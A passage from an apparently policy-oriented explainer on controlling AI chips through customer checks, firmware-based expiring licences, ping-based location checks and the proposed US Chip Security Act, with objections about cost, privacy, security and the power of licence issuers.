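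Customer checks work on old chips without any change to the hardware. The January 2026 rule on H200 exports to China requires exporters to describe how the buyer checks its customers and to list any planned remote users in China and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Unlike that rule, the November rule on remote access can apply to chips sold years ago.

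Other US rules do not restrict existing chips. The May guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies lets data centre operators who follow the export rules keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice", according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

A provider can easily notice a customer who wants 10,000 chips for three months, but will find it much harder to pick out someone running a dangerous model on five H100s, which would cost less than $14 an hour at October's prices. Customers can also use false names or front companies. Owners who use their own chips have no provider to check them.

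### Licences that expire

A more ambitious idea, known as offline licensing, is to make chips stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their permission. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, and Onni Aarne and colleagues at CNAS described such a system in 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a simple version that could run on existing chips.

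The regulator would issue each licence as a small file with a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The file names one chip, has its own number and allows a certain amount of use, measured in clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The chip would then work as follows:

1. When it starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware.
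2. It looks for a licence with a valid signature, made out to that chip and with a higher number than any it has used before. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.
3. It permanently records the licence's number, so that nobody can use the same licence again, and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

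Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles a second, so it would use up the licence in a little over six days. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can get licences by email and load them by hand.

Such a system would make chips depend on regular licence renewals, as warheads depend on fresh tritium. With attrition of 4% a year alone, half of all chips would still be running after 17 years. If every licence lasted a month and owners couldn't save them up, all licensed chips would stop within a month of the last renewal. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after receiving proof that a chip has used its old ones.

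The length of a licence also depends on the chip's design. To stop people from using a licence twice, the chip has to record it in memory that nobody can rewrite, such as tiny fuses that can blow only once. Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If a chip had 100 and used one per licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days for the chip to run for five years.

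People might get around the licensing system by loading older firmware that lacks the licence check, tampering with the meter or stealing the regulator's key. Public documents suggest that the H100 can already reject unsigned and outdated firmware. But if the manufacturer signs a faulty version, owners who have installed it could exploit the fault indefinitely. Something like this happened in 2021, when Nvidia accidentally released software that removed a limit on how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency.

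Physical attacks on the chip are harder to prevent, but Petrie argues that they might need expensive equipment and would be difficult to carry out on thousands of chips. That difficulty would protect better against large training runs than against the use of released models, since running GLM-5.4 requires breaking only five chips.

Existing chips get the licence check only if their owners install it. Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of warranties and future chip purchases. Scher and colleagues add that manufacturers could bundle it with important security updates. These incentives would work on a cloud company that buys new chips every year but not on a smuggler, and a country already banned from buying new chips has no future purchases to lose.

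### What exists and what needs new chips

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust firmware version would take about six months to develop and could reach existing chips within a year. Chips with the mechanism built into the hardware would take two to four years. CNAS (2024) suggested starting with firmware licences on chips exported to places where smuggling is likely.

Petrie (2025) proposed building new chips with an off-switch made up of many small security blocks. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use only 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. An attacker would find it much harder to disable thousands of blocks than a single switch.

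Little of this exists yet. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress in the year after CNAS published its proposals. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to slow a chip down instead of stopping it. In a simulation of an A100, restricting parts of the memory system to an eighth of their normal capacity or speed cut performance by up to 80%. But a real version would need a new chip design.

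Checking where chips are is closer to being practical. In a ping-based system, a server at a known location sends a chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away:

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000

Several servers can narrow down the area where a chip could be. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies it, because another machine could then answer in the chip's place.

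CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that such a system would be affordable but not cheap. It recommends adding physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and warns that location checks have significant weaknesses that have received too little attention.

The US Congress is considering a location requirement in the Chip Security Act. The Senate's annual defence bill was due to include it, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), and Congress was still negotiating in mid-November. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have been diverted. The department could choose inspections instead of pings,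 and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years.

The bill covers chips when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country, so it would not affect most installed chips until they changed hands. It would allow but not require the department to record where every exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, argues that this record should be compulsory because it would help to verify a later treaty.

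The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could do what the bill requires. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

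The Chip Security Act would not create expiring licences. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a paper supporting the bill, notes that the bill may not be read as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

| Measure | Possible with installed chips? | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Yes | Proposed, but no country has a full system |
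| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | Required under some US export rules |
| Location checks by ping | Often, with new firmware | Before Congress as one option for exported chips |
| Expiring licences in firmware | Yes, if owners install them | Designed, but not in use |
| Expiring licences in hardware | No | Proposed for future chips |
| Slowing chips down remotely | No | Tested in simulation |

### Objections to controlling hardware

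None of these measures would do much about **consumer graphics cards**. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these cards out of their analysis, and Scher and colleagues set their limit high enough to spare hobbyists. The treaty would cover a large cluster of gaming cards but not a single card running a small model. If a model that small became catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to monitor ordinary homes or accept that they could not control its use.

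Lowering the size limit raises the cost, because inspectors have to cover more sites and more owners have to move their chips. A government that wants to prevent only very large training runs could spend much less by watching several hundred sites and leaving smaller ones alone, but people could still run released models at the smaller sites.

Companies also worry about privacy. Inspectors could learn trade secrets, and a full register would show rivals and foreign governments where a country's computing power is. Licences can reveal less, since the regulator needs only a chip's identification number to issue one. Future chips might also make it possible to prove that a rule is being followed without revealing what the chips are computing. But most of these methods need years of research, so an agreement made soon would have to rely on inspectors with physical access.

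Some security experts object that any control built into a chip gives hackers a new way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls while keeping a way to listen in. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. A system that only reports a chip's location carries less risk than one that can switch it off, so the objection is weaker against the Chip Security Act, which doesn't require an off-switch, than against expiring licences, which need one.

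The most serious objection concerns **the power of whoever issues the licences**. A government could use them to shut down a political opponent's company or threaten another country's hospitals and banks. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators on each licence, either from all of them or from a fraction such as two-thirds. If all must sign, any one regulator can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If two-thirds are enough, no single regulator can do this, but any group of more than a third can still cut off a country by refusing to sign.

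Longer licences would give a country more time to negotiate or find replacements if it was cut off, and would protect users if the licensing system broke down. But they would delay an emergency shutdown by the same amount. With six-day licences, regulators could stop a dangerous training run within a week, but a technical failure could also stop every licensed hospital system in that time. Governments could reduce that danger by requiring licences only for chips in very large clusters, but people could then keep running released models on smaller clusters without permission.
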